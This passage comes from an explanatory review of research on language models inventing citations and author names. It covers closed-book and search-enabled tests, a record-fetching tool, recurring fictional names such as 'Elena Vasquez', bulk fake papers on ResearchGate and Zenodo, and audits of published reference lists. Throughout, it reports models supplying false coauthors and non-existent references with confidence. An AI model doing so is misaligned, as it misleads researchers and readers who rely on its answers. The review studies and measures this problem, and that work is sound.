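GPT-4o and Claude do not expose their internal activity, so the researchers used two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. They recorded each model's internal state at the end of the question, before it had written any names, and used that state to predict the paper's citation count. The predictions explained 62% of the variation in log citation counts for Qwen and 59% for Mistral. Predictions from the words of the title explained only 13%, so the internal states reflect more than the popularity of a topic. Papers with higher predicted citation counts also had lower error rates, although the rates were high throughout. In Qwen, they fell from 99% for the tenth of papers with the lowest predictions to 84% for the tenth with the highest.

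This signal resembles the features for known and unknown entities in Google's Gemma models, extended here to paper titles. To test whether it affects the answers, the researchers took the difference between the average internal states for correct and incorrect answers. They then pushed each model away from the "correct" side while it answered 50 questions that it could normally answer. Qwen's error rate rose from 10% to 70%, and Mistral's from 36% to 82%. Random pushes of the same strength also raised error rates, to 30–48% in Qwen and 48–52% in Mistral, so only part of the increase is specific to the signal. Pushing the models toward the "correct" side did not help them with papers they had failed on, so making a paper seem familiar evidently does not supply the missing names.

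### What the closed-book figures leave out

The prompt required a list of names and gave models no acceptable way to say they didn't know. The error rates show how often these models were wrong when they had to answer. A chatbot that can decline would probably give fewer false names, although the study did not measure how many fewer. In a smaller test with DeepSeek-R1, rewording the prompt made almost no difference, but none of the versions let the model abstain.

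The three models date from 2024 and 2025, and all the papers date from 2019 or earlier. Older papers have had more time to enter the training text, so the results may understate the errors on recent work. The models also could not look anything up, as most people would want a research assistant to do for a question like this.

### The same problem with web search

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with search switched on. They asked the models for references in BibTeX, a plain-text format that many scientists use to store bibliographic records. The 931 papers came from artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, and fell into three groups: highly cited papers from 2010–2022, little-cited papers from 2015–2025, and recent papers from 2025–2026,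 most of which appeared too late to be in the models' training data.

A typical request named the paper by its title and first author, followed by "et al." The models gave the correct first author's surname in 91% of cases, but the request had already supplied it, so the figure is weak evidence that they can find out who wrote a paper. The false QSYM author list would also pass this test, because its first surname is Yun.

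Under a stricter check that required all the surnames to match, 80% of the lists were correct. The share was 87% for highly cited papers, 77% for little-cited ones and 68% for recent ones. Even these figures somewhat overstate accuracy, because the check ignored given names and initials, and when a paper had only one or two authors, the request had already named them all.

Still, search seems to help a great deal with obscure papers. Most of the little-cited group had fewer than ten citations, and for papers in that range, the models Zhong and colleagues tested got fewer than one name in twenty right from memory. The two studies used different models, papers and scoring rules, and only one supplied the first author, so subtracting one result from the other would be meaningless. But those differences could hardly explain a gap this large.

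### Why complete lists did not match

Of the 2,793 records that the models wrote, 310 had the correct first surname but failed the stricter check. Rao and Callison-Burch sorted these by cause:

| Cause | Share of the 310 |
|---|---|
| Shortened list, with coauthors left out | 33% |
| Different treatment of accents, prefixes or multi-word surnames | 27% |
| Largely different names | 23% |
| Extra authors | 17% |

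The formatting cases are not errors by the model, and removing them would raise the share of correct lists to about 83%. Shortened lists leave out authors but add no false names. Only the last two causes involve false names, and together they affect about 4% of all records. In the closed-book results, by contrast, a false name replaced almost every missing one.

Some of the remaining failures happened because the model described the wrong paper. When asked for a conference abstract on a urinary tract cancer, GPT-5 returned a journal article on the same disease by the same first author, published the same year. Such cases were rare. Only 14 of the 1,372 records with any error had three or more fields taken from a different work.

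The models searched in 97% of cases, so failure to search was not the main problem either. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that a model often finds the right page and then writes the record from memory instead of copying it. They could not confirm this because the companies' interfaces do not show where each field comes from, but the accuracy figures are consistent with it. Across all fields, 93% of entries were correct for highly cited papers and 65% for recent ones, although the models had searched for both.

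### Fetching a record by its identifier

If rewriting causes the errors, a model should do better when a database supplies the record. Rao and Callison-Burch built a tool called clibib that fetches records without having a language model write any part of them. Given an identifier such as a DOI, it fetches the record from a server running the reference manager Zotero's software, which gathers metadata from publishers and scholarly databases. If that fails, it tries Crossref.

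The experiments used clibib in two ways. In the first, GPT-5 and Claude could call clibib while they searched. The share of correct fields rose from 81% to 85%, but 4.8% of the fields that had been correct became incorrect. In the second, all three models first wrote a record as usual. A program then fetched the database's version and prompted the model to revise its record by comparing the two. The share of correct fields rose from 84% to 92%, and the share of records with no errors rose from 51% to 78%. Only 0.8% of the correct fields became incorrect.

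Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the second method's advantage to separating search from revision. But the first method also required the model to find the identifier itself, while in the second the program took the web address or DOI from the benchmark's data. A person with only a title and a surname would not have that identifier, so the second result is better read as showing what the method can do when given a correct one.

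The benefit for author names is also hard to judge. With the first method, the author score rose by only 0.4 points, while the largest gains were in issue numbers, page numbers and DOIs. But the author score covered only the surname supplied in the request. A fetched record normally contains the full author list, so clibib should restore missing coauthors, but these scores could not show that. About 11% of lookups under the first method found nothing, rising to 15% for recent papers, where the models most needed help.

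The researchers had drawn much of their answer key from the same Zotero server, which could have inflated the gains. So they repeated the comparison in the three fields where they had also consulted other databases, and found a slightly larger improvement. This is reassuring for AI and medicine, but less so for quantum computing, where the second database covered fewer than one paper in ten.

### Are names worse than other fields?

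Models often get a paper's first author right but its coauthors wrong. The clearest evidence comes from Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed a reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it without search. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, the journal was correct 97% of the time and the year 96%, but the author list only 52%. The usual error was a correct first author followed by invented coauthors.

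| Field | Correct without search (Topaz and colleagues, 26 models) | Correct with search (Rao and Callison-Burch, 3 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Journal or other venue | 97.1% | 87.6% |
| Year | 95.8% | 88.3% |
| First author's surname | not reported | 90.7% (supplied in the request) |
| Whole author list | 51.7% | 79.6% |
| Title | required to match | 80.6% |
| Page numbers | not tested | 77.5% |
| DOI | required unless another identifier worked | 75.5% |

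The two columns aren't comparable because the first covers only real papers that the models had identified successfully, while the second covers every answer, including some with no usable record. In the second column, author lists are about as accurate as titles, but most of the title errors were small differences in wording or formatting. If those are ignored, author lists are less accurate than titles, journals and years, and somewhat more accurate than DOIs and page numbers. For recent papers, author lists were about as accurate as years and journals (68% versus 67% for each).

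Models without search may do even worse on identifiers. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) asked a model to fill in the details of 50 publications. The model left the DOI blank for 38 and gave a wrong one for the other 12. The models that Topaz and colleagues tested did better, giving a working identifier for 72% of the real papers they named. A wrong DOI is easier to notice than a wrong author, because it leads to the wrong page or to nothing.

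A small study of GPT-4.1 shows that whether a model has correctly named a paper's author can depend on the definition of "author". Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked the model for five papers on each of 20 topics in computer science. One of the answers was Mega, a real paper on neural networks, which GPT-4.1 credited to X. Ma, J. Xu, Y. Sun, Y. He and J. Lin. Xuezhe Ma was the first author, but the other four names are false, and all seven real coauthors, including Graham Neubig and Luke Zettlemoyer, are missing. The list would pass a check of the first surname, but its Jaccard error rate is 11/12, or 92%.

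Niimi (2025) analyzed the same experiment at greater length in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* and found that titles and first authors became accurate at lower citation counts than journals, volumes and page numbers did. Publication years hardly improved, which conflicts with the 96% that Topaz and colleagues found. Niimi's result is the weaker of the two because it comes from 100 records from one model.

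Niimi also reports near-verbatim recall for papers with more than roughly 1,000 citations, but Zhong and colleagues found many false names on papers cited far more often than that. In Niimi's study, GPT-4.1 chose which papers to recommend, so it could favor those it had learned well. Niimi's measure of textual similarity was also lenient, giving the Mega record 0.80 out of 1 despite its false coauthors.

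### Models released since

Topaz and colleagues tested models released up to May 2026, and the newer ones were considerably better at completing author lists. Among real papers with a working identifier, GPT-4o gave the right authors 30% of the time and GPT-5.5 gave them 68% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate model in Zhong and colleagues' experiment, gave them 29% of the time, compared with 79% for Claude Opus 4.6. The two Claude models identified real papers about equally often, so the improvement was in describing them. Some of it may come from more recent training data or from size, since Opus is Anthropic's larger line of models.

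Declining has also become more common, but only in a few models. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52% of the requests and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 15%, each replying that it could not supply reliable details. The other 24 models declined fewer than 3%. Zhong and colleagues' forced-answer results would therefore be a particularly poor guide to how a model like Opus 4.8 behaves in practice.

Some newer models almost never invent citations to statutes. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of questions about Thai law, checked whether the sections that models cited from memory existed. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. Some small models still invented about a fifth of theirs. Statutes are easier to cite without inventing something than author lists are, because a country has a limited number of laws and a guessed section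 number will often exist. Neither Zhong and colleagues nor Topaz and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 on author lists, and error rates from 2024 and 2025 may well be higher than these models' rates would be.

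## Experiments that leave the choice of names to the model

When someone asks a chatbot for sources on a topic, the model chooses both the papers and their authors. A person checking the answer has no known author list to compare it with, and must first find out whether each paper exists. Most researchers who run experiments of this kind therefore count false references and report much less about the names in them.

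Researchers ran such tests within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics typical of first-year university courses, then searched for all 636 works the models cited. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were to works that do not exist. Among the references to real works, 14% of GPT-3.5's and 6% of GPT-4's had errors in the authors' names, mostly minor ones such as initials attached to the wrong coauthor. These figures probably understate errors in names, because Walters and Wilder counted a work as real only if both its title and its authors nearly matched those of an existing work. Under that rule, the QSYM answer, which had the right title but five wrong names, might well have counted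 as a fabricated work.

The same year, Gravel and D'Amours-Gravel, in *Learning to fake it*, put 20 medical questions to ChatGPT and found that 41 of its 59 references (69%) were fabricated. *The utility of ChatGPT in the assessment of literature* reports that 66% of 115 references were fabricated in answers to questions about preventing migraine. But Sharun, Banu and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT and artificial hallucinations in stem cell research*, found that only 15% of the 86 references in ChatGPT's essays on stem cells were fabricated. Another eight described real works but contained errors, and five of those eight had errors in the author list. The choice of topics probably explains much of the difference. The stem-cell essays covered 20 broad keywords that ChatGPT had picked as the most important in the field, whereas some of the migraine questions were about drugs that have no role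 in treating migraine, so there was little to cite.

### Ten models and 69,557 references

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, ran a much larger test on ten small and mid-sized models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral, all without search. The prompts covered about a hundred topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. In each prompt, Naser asked for at least eight papers with all their authors, either the most influential papers on a topic or recent advances. Naser ran each prompt three times.

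A program looked up the resulting 69,557 references in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar and scored each out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. Naser counted a reference as real if it scored at least 80 and as hallucinated otherwise. By this measure, the hallucination rate ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

A reference with the right title and year scores 80 even if every author is wrong, so the audit would count the QSYM answer as real. It therefore provides a lot of evidence about invented works but almost none about corrupted author lists.

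The threshold is also strict about titles. Of the references that Naser counted as hallucinated, 58% scored between 65 and 79. When another model searched the web for 75 references in that range, it found that 71 were real. Only 6% of the supposed hallucinations had no detectable resemblance to any indexed publication. With a threshold of 65, the hallucination rates range from 9.3% to 23.8%. Most of the failures therefore seem to be garbled versions of real references.

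The headline rates for each model may also err in the other direction, by understating how often freely written references failed the test. The hallucination rate was 74.1% for requests for recent papers and 55.0% for requests for influential ones, but only 41.7% for all references. An overall rate can't be lower than both of its parts, so the total must include something else, probably the answers to a third kind of prompt, which gave the models a list of candidate papers and asked them to choose five. Copying from a list requires no recall, so including those answers would lower each model's rate.

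Other large tests found different ranges. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) collected 17,443 references from four models and could confirm no more than 47.5% of any model's references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes GhostCite, a test of 13 models that found hallucination rates from 14% to 95%. A figure for how often AI invents references is worth quoting only with the model, the prompt and the matching rule.

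Comparisons within Naser's data are more useful, and they fit the theory that obscure facts cause more errors. Every model did worse on recent papers than on influential ones. The error rate was lowest in AI (26.6%) and highest in structural engineering (50.1%), much as Zhong and colleagues found for computer science and materials science. Newer models were not always better. OpenAI's error rate fell from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with GPT-5-mini, but Anthropic's rose from 48.8% with Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% with Haiku 4.5. Naser left out the largest models then available, and companies have since released much stronger ones.

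Naser also ran a control condition in which the prompts told the models not to cite anything, and the 3,030 answers contained no references. Naser concludes that models don't invent references unless someone asks for them. But the result shows only that the models followed the instruction, because the control condition didn't test what they do when a prompt doesn't mention references.

### Agreement as a sign that a reference is real

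Titles that only one of the ten models gave matched a real work 16.5% of the time, while those that three or more gave did so 95.6% of the time. Similarly, references that a single model gave in at least two of its three runs were real 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those it gave only once. Naser attributes this to real papers leaving a stable trace in training data, while guesses come out differently each time.

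The candidate lists may also have inflated these figures, since several models choosing from the same list of real papers would naturally agree. Agreement on a title gives no information about the authors, and the experiments with fictional experts show that a model can repeat an invented name very reliably.

Naser then trained a classifier to detect hallucinated references from their text alone, using 27 features such as title length, year and number of authors. Given one real and one hallucinated reference at random, it scored the hallucinated one as more likely to be hallucinated about 88% of the time, or 83% when the references came from a model that was not in its training data. The hallucinated references had slightly fewer authors (1.8 on average, compared with 2.1) and used "et al." less often (5% versus 22%). But the number of authors alone gave the right ranking only 58% of the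 time, which is little better than chance.

This is compatible with the padded author lists that Zhong and colleagues observed, since those belonged to real papers with a single author. When a model makes up a whole paper, it tends to list a small team of authors.

### Whose names appear

A false reference might name established researchers, plausible strangers, or placeholders such as "John Smith". People who examined ChatGPT's early references mostly noticed established researchers. Fiorillo (2026), in *Confabulated references in the age of AI*, writes that many of the fabrications in the study of 59 medical references used authors with relevant earlier publications. The migraine study also mentions false references that named real researchers in the field. Tan, Xin and Wu (2024), in *ChatGPT in medicine*, add that when an invented paper had several authors, those people had published together.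 This is their impression from using ChatGPT, and they give no count. One would expect this pattern from a model that has learned who works with whom.

Models also tend to cite prominent work, which probably affects the names they supply. Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, removed the references from 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4 to fill the gaps. About 64% of its suggestions existed, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the original references. The invented references were similar to the real suggestions in title length and year, and were more common where the original reference was to a little-cited paper.

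Apart from this preference for famous work, the suggested references that exist are hard to tell from a human's choices. Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, had GPT-4o write reference lists for 10,000 papers and discarded the references that did not exist. Using only the citations among the remaining works, a program distinguished GPT-4o's lists from the human ones 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

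Models seem to invent people when they run out of real ones they can name. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which models were asked over 100 rounds to name real people in a given profession, excluding anyone they had already named. Models that could no longer find a new valid name repeated earlier ones, made people up or named real people from other professions. For Qwen 2.5, 71% of the names were invalid for the profession. Across all models, more than 90% of the invalid names were missing from the study's reference sets, which came from Wikipedia. But most working professionals have no Wikipedia article, so some of these people may well exist.

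These tests show little sign of placeholder names. The nearest example is a GPT-3.5 bibliography that Walters and Wilder found, with a note saying that its entries were samples and did not represent real sources. Zhong and colleagues found that false surnames roughly follow the mix in the literature, which also counts against a heavy reliance on names like "John Smith". Nobody has yet looked up every author in a large set of invented references, so the proportion who are real researchers is unknown.

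### Thirty prompts for fictional experts

Requests for fictional researchers produce a much narrower range of names. Brzozowski and Chung, of Samsung's AI centre in Warsaw, noticed this while studying models that other researchers had trained on text written by Claude. The name "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" kept appearing in five unrelated subjects. In March 2026, they began asking nine versions of Claude, ten of GPT and one of Gemini to invent experts.

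One set of 30 prompts asked for one person, such as a marine biologist for a short biography or the lead author of a fictional paper. Another 30 asked for two people, such as the directors of a research lab, and a third set asked for three. Some versions of GPT received only the first set, and only Claude and Gemini received the third.

Each company's models had their own default names. Gemini 2.5 Flash used "Aris Thorne" in 93% of its answers and paired that name with "Lena Petrova" in 37% of its answers about two people. GPT's most distinctive name was "Elara Voss", which appeared in up to 23% of its answers and was not regularly paired with any other name. When asked for one expert, Claude Sonnet 4 used "Elena Vasquez" two-thirds of the time. When asked for two people, it used both "Elena Vasquez" and "Marcus Chen" in 7 of 30 answers (23%). Claude Opus 4 often added a third person, "Amara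 Okafor" or "Amara Okonkwo", and all three appeared together in up to 20% of its answers.

Thirty answers are enough to show that a name is common but too few to measure how common. By a standard formula, a name appearing in 7 out of 30 answers is compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 41%. The same problem affects comparisons between versions.

Brzozowski and Chung say that the names appear in pairs and trios far more often than expected by chance. Their percentages make it possible to check this for Claude. The table gives counts out of 30 answers, and its last column shows how many answers would contain both names if the names occurred independently.

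| Claude version | Vasquez (one expert) | Vasquez (two experts) | Chen (two experts) | Both together | Both, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 20 | 18 | 9 | 7 | 5.4 |
| Opus 4 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 6 | 2.9 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 1.9 |
| Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
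| Opus 4.7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The 23% for Sonnet 4 is weak evidence that the model pairs the two names. Both were so common in its answers that they would appear together by chance seven or more times in about 19% of such experiments. The evidence is stronger across all nine versions, where the two names appeared together in 26 of 270 answers, about twice the 13 expected by chance. The pairing is probably real, though some prompts may suit both names.

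### Did the developers suppress the names?

Brzozowski and Chung also argue that developers actively suppress these names when they release new versions. Their evidence is the decline in the table, which is far from steady. When asked for one expert, Sonnet 4 used "Elena Vasquez" 20 times and Sonnet 4.5 only twice, but Opus 4.5, released later, used it nine times. The versions also belong to three model lines that differ in size. The counts are consistent with Anthropic discouraging the name, but also with the name fading because the training data changed.

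A model can use one name less often without becoming more inventive. Brzozowski and Chung note that "Priya" replaced "Elena" in later versions of Claude. The results also depend heavily on the prompt. They cite a test by the blogger Jochen Voss in which Sonnet 4.5 named a software developer "Marcus Chen" in all 100 runs. In their own 30 prompts for a single expert, the same version never used that name.

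The paper gives the peak rate for "Elena Vasquez" as 66%, 67% and 73% in different places, and its text describes a continuous fall that the table does not show. The 66% and 67% figures differ only in rounding, and the 73% may come from the prompts for three people. These inconsistencies do not affect the main finding that the most common names differ from one model family to another.

### From prompts to ResearchGate

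Brzozowski and Chung next searched for the names on ResearchGate, a networking site where researchers post their papers. After removing duplicates and reviewing the rest by hand, they had 436 publication records with default names. "Aris Thorne" had at least three papers, with coauthors including "Lena Petrova", and "Marcus Chen" had two.

The largest cluster centres on the profile of a "Mei-Lin Zhang" at Covenant University in Nigeria. In May 2026 it listed 35 papers with no citations, on subjects that included oil refining, farm advice, medical imaging and network security. Zhang is the last author on all of them. "Elena Vasquez" is a coauthor of at least three, one of which also lists "Aris Thorne". These two names are the defaults of two rival companies' models. Somebody verified the profile with a university email address, so a real person presumably controls it. The spread of subjects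 and the coauthors' names make it very likely that a model supplied at least some of the bylines.

Two of the papers with "Elena Vasquez" date from October 2024, seven months before Anthropic released Sonnet 4, the model that uses the name most. An earlier model may also have used it, but the experiment tested no version of Claude from before May 2025. The name is therefore not a reliable sign that Sonnet 4 in particular wrote a paper.

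Brzozowski and Chung also counted papers by month by searching for pairs of the default surnames. As a control, they searched for pairs of surnames with similar origins, such as Ramirez instead of Vasquez and Liu instead of Chen. Counts for the default surnames rose sharply from December 2025 to a peak of 62 pages in April 2026, while counts for the control surnames stayed between 2 and 11 pages a month. The totals are not comparable, because the researchers fetched up to three pages of search results for each default query and only one for each control query, so the sudden rise is better evidence than the size of the gap.

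All the default surnames became more common at the same time, whichever company's model they came from. Brzozowski and Chung conclude that a wave of people producing fake papers caused the increase, rather than the release of any one model. This conclusion is in tension with their claim that the dates of such papers reliably indicate when a model was in use.

### 1,655 records on Zenodo

The clearest evidence of deception comes from Zenodo. Maiberg (2026) points out in *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* that anyone with a free Zenodo account can obtain a DOI. Brzozowski and Chung searched the site for *Journal of Functional Materials* and *Journal of Computer Engineering*, two journal titles they had seen on papers with default names. Neither title has a matching entry in Crossref. The search returned 1,661 records, of which six were copies of legitimate papers from a real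 journal with a similar name, deposited by their authors. The other 1,655 had DOIs from Zenodo itself.

A mismatch between two dates exposed these records. Uploaders to Zenodo enter a paper's publication date themselves, and for these records the year was between 2020 and 2023. But Zenodo registers its DOIs through an agency called DataCite, whose server records the time of each registration, and uploaders can't change that time. For 99% of the records, it fell in March or April 2026.

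A gap between the two dates is not suspicious in itself, because researchers often deposit old papers years after publication. When they do, the record normally links to the publisher's version, as it did for the six legitimate papers. None of the 1,655 records had such a link, and they arrived at a rate of more than 25 a day after years of almost no uploads. (The monthly totals of 991 and 666 add up to two more than the number of records, one of the paper's small inconsistencies.)

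Both journals have websites, which publish papers under the same titles with DOIs that don't resolve. One of the identification numbers on these sites belongs to a genuine Chinese journal. The DataCite times can't rule out that some of the papers appeared on the websites before 2026, but the bulk uploads and missing links make deliberate backdating much more likely.

The records are less clear on default names. The most frequent author, "Elena Vasquez", appears on only 77 of the 1,655 records (under 5%). "Liam Chen" follows with 74, "Sofia Jensen" with 48 and "Sofia Rodriguez" with 40. Eight Italian-sounding names have exactly 17 papers each, which suggests a program was rotating through a fixed list. Of these names, only "Elena Vasquez" was a default in the experiments.

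Brzozowski and Chung stress that they found her at the top of the list without searching for her. However, they chose the two journals because the journals' titles had already appeared alongside default names, so the search was not fully independent of those names. They also describe all 1,655 records as the work of nonexistent authors. They showed that the journal in every record is false, but did not show that every author is nonexistent. As of May 2026, Semantic Scholar had not indexed any of the records.

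### What a default name proves

Brzozowski and Chung propose using default names to identify machine-written text. How well this works depends on how common papers with machine-invented authors are. Suppose a website holds a million papers, 1,000 of which have invented authors. If 5% of those list "Elena Vasquez", there are 50 such papers. If one genuine paper in 100,000 is by a real Elena Vasquez, there are about 10 more. Five out of six papers under the name then have invented authors. But if only 10 of the million papers have invented authors, the chance that a paper by "Elena Vasquez" is one of them is about one in twenty.

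These numbers are made up, but they show why the same name is stronger evidence of an invented author on a repository full of bulk uploads than in an established medical journal. In either, a real researcher could come under suspicion because of their name. Two default names together are stronger evidence than one, and the evidence is stronger still if neither person can be traced to the stated institution.

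A default name can also appear on a page that no model wrote. Brzozowski and Chung found "Elena Vasquez" among the sample testimonials in a website template. Anyone who uses the template and forgets to replace the samples will publish her name. Michał Brzozowski told Maiberg that the names may soon stop identifying particular models, because the text every company collects for training now contains them.

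The main limit on applying these results to scholarship is that every prompt asked for fictional people. The results are a good guide to the names a model supplies when somebody asks for an author to put on a fake paper or an expert for a website. They apply poorly to the reference list of a real manuscript, because there the model has a title and a field to work from and tends to supply names that fit them. Default names should therefore be more common in bylines than in references, although no experiment has compared the two directly.

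### Why models settle on a few names

The names' frequency in the training text works badly as a general explanation for them, although it is the simplest one. Brzozowski and Chung mention a blogger, Guillaume Laforge, who found "Dr. Thorne" 204 times in a collection of science fiction book descriptions. Another writer, Max Read, suggested that "Elara Voss" combines two characters from video games. Each account might be true of the name it covers.

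Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, examined the names in 20,000 short stories from four models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. "Elias" appeared in 26.5% of the stories, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elara" in 13.1%. They then looked for the names in contemporary novels and in the public training text of OLMo 3, the Allen Institute's model. The table gives occurrences per million words.

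| Name | Models' stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining text | Fiction in post-training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |

All three names are more common in the post-training stories than in the other sources, but still at least ten times rarer than in the models' own stories, so something in training must have amplified them. Of the 78,958 stories in OLMo's post-training data, only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words most typical of the models' stories, including these names, "lighthouse" and "clockmaker".

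The words become more common in the later stages of OLMo's post-training, which hints at where the repetition comes from. They appeared in 3.0% of the stories in the example answers the model first imitates, 8.0% in the next stage, when it learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, and 10.9% in the stage after that, when it learns from rewards. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content leaves a small stock of harmless stories, which the model then overuses. They did not retrain a model without those stories, so this remains a hypothesis. The idea that post-training causes the repetition goes back at least to *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024), which reported more repeated names in GPT-3.5 Turbo's stories than in those of earlier OpenAI models.

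A second proposal attributes the narrow choice of names to the people who compare the model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes evidence that they tend to prefer text to which a model already assigns a high probability, even when two answers are equally correct. Training on their choices would then make the model more conventional. This preference, called *typicality bias*, could explain why a model uses fewer names, but it doesn't easily explain why one of them is "Elara", which hardly occurs in human writing. The paper also reports that training on example answers does not always narrow a model's output and can make it too varied, depending on the model and the data.

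A third possibility is that names spread from one model to another, because companies often train models on text from other models. Brzozowski and colleagues' earlier discovery of "Elena Rodriguez" shows how a name can spread this way. This would help explain why rival companies' models share "Elias" and "Elara", but not where the names came from. The three explanations are compatible, since a few stories could introduce a name, preference training could make it more common, and machine-written training text could spread it.

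The models can produce other names. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages and measured the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a first name. If four of ten characters are called Elara and the other six all have different names, 12 of the 90 ordered pairs match, so the chance is 13%. In the models' ordinary stories, this chance averaged 7.3%.

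They then had each model write a story with blanks in place of names and suggest five sets of names, with a probability for each set. Choosing among the sets according to those probabilities reduced repetition by 89%. A program that also avoided names it had already used reduced the chance of a match to 0.4%. The default names evidently come from how a model chooses when it has to give one answer, not from a lack of alternatives.

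Banning the usual names worked much less well. The models repeated other names instead, and less than half as many of the names belonged to real people. A developer who blocked the name "Elena Vasquez" could expect roughly the same result, and anyone who screens papers for default names would have to keep finding the new ones.

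## Audits of author names in published reference lists

Audits count the false references that remain in published papers after authors have had the chance to remove them, which experiments on model output don't measure. The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from January 2020 to August 2025. Most of the papers come from three preprint servers, which host work that often hasn't been peer reviewed yet: arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). The rest are a random 10% of recent articles in PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's archive of biomedical journals.

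### Counting titles that do not exist

The audit checks whether a work with the cited title exists and ignores the cited authors. The researchers left out references that give no title, 18.2% of the total. A program looked for each remaining title in a combined index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, allowing for small differences in wording, and matched 95.1% of the rest. GPT-4o-mini then set aside entries that cited news stories, reports and other non-academic material, and re-read titles that the software had extracted badly. That left 1.54% without a match. The researchers searched for these on Google Scholar and accepted a title if it had its own record or if at least three other works mentioned it.

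Because a small and fairly steady share of references had no match even before ChatGPT, the researchers don't classify individual ones. For each month *t*, they estimate:

excess rate in month *t* = unmatched share in month *t* − unmatched share in November 2022

The calculation holds constant the mix of journals and conferences cited. The researchers use November 2022 as the baseline because ChatGPT appeared at the very end of that month, and they treat any excess over that month's rate as hallucinated. They multiply the excess rate by the number of references to estimate how many are false. In August 2025, for example, new arXiv papers had about 860,000 references that the program could check, and an excess rate of 0.39% gives about 3,350 false ones.

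| Collection | References in the audit | Excess rate, August 2025 | Estimated false references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million (10% sample) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The researchers evidently scaled the PubMed Central count up from their sample to the whole archive, and it makes up almost two-thirds of the monthly total. They estimate 146,932 non-existent references for all of 2025, but their data stop in August, so they projected the last four months from an exponential curve fitted to the earlier ones. The annual figure is therefore less exact than it looks, but the rise is clear in all four collections and persisted when the researchers changed the matching thresholds.

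Most of the affected papers contain only a few such references. Over the period, the share of arXiv papers with at least half of their references unmatched rose by 0.1 percentage points. The share with some unmatched references, but no more than 10%, rose by 3.6 points.

### Errors that predate language models

Subtracting the baseline addresses much of the objection that the audits have merely started looking for mistakes people always made. But it assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their 2022 level, and they might have grown for other reasons, for instance if databases became slower to index new papers.

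To test the assumption, the researchers drew 100 unmatched references from each collection for the third quarter of 2025, and eight students searched for each one by hand, without using language models. In all four collections, the share of references to non-existent papers agreed with the estimate, within a margin of roughly ten points either way. A large rise in ordinary errors would probably have produced a gap between the two figures.

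*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* makes a similar comparison of author names in references from the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences. Misspelled, missing and extra authors were common, so the researchers counted only references in which more than half of the listed authors were wrong. They found none in 2021 and 46 in 2025, in 15 of 353 papers. The 46 include references to works that don't exist, for which they counted every author as wrong. But only 38 references had missing or reworded titles, so at least eight of the 46 must cite real works with mostly false authors. Four conferences are a small sample, but old habits of careless citation can't easily explain a change from none to 46.

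The link to language models rests on timing and correlation, so neither comparison proves that a model wrote any particular reference. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, arXiv subfields with more signs of machine-written text also had higher excess rates (correlation 0.44), and the same held for individual papers. None of the 2025 conference papers acknowledged using AI to generate references, although all four conferences required authors to disclose AI use.

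### Whose names the false references carry

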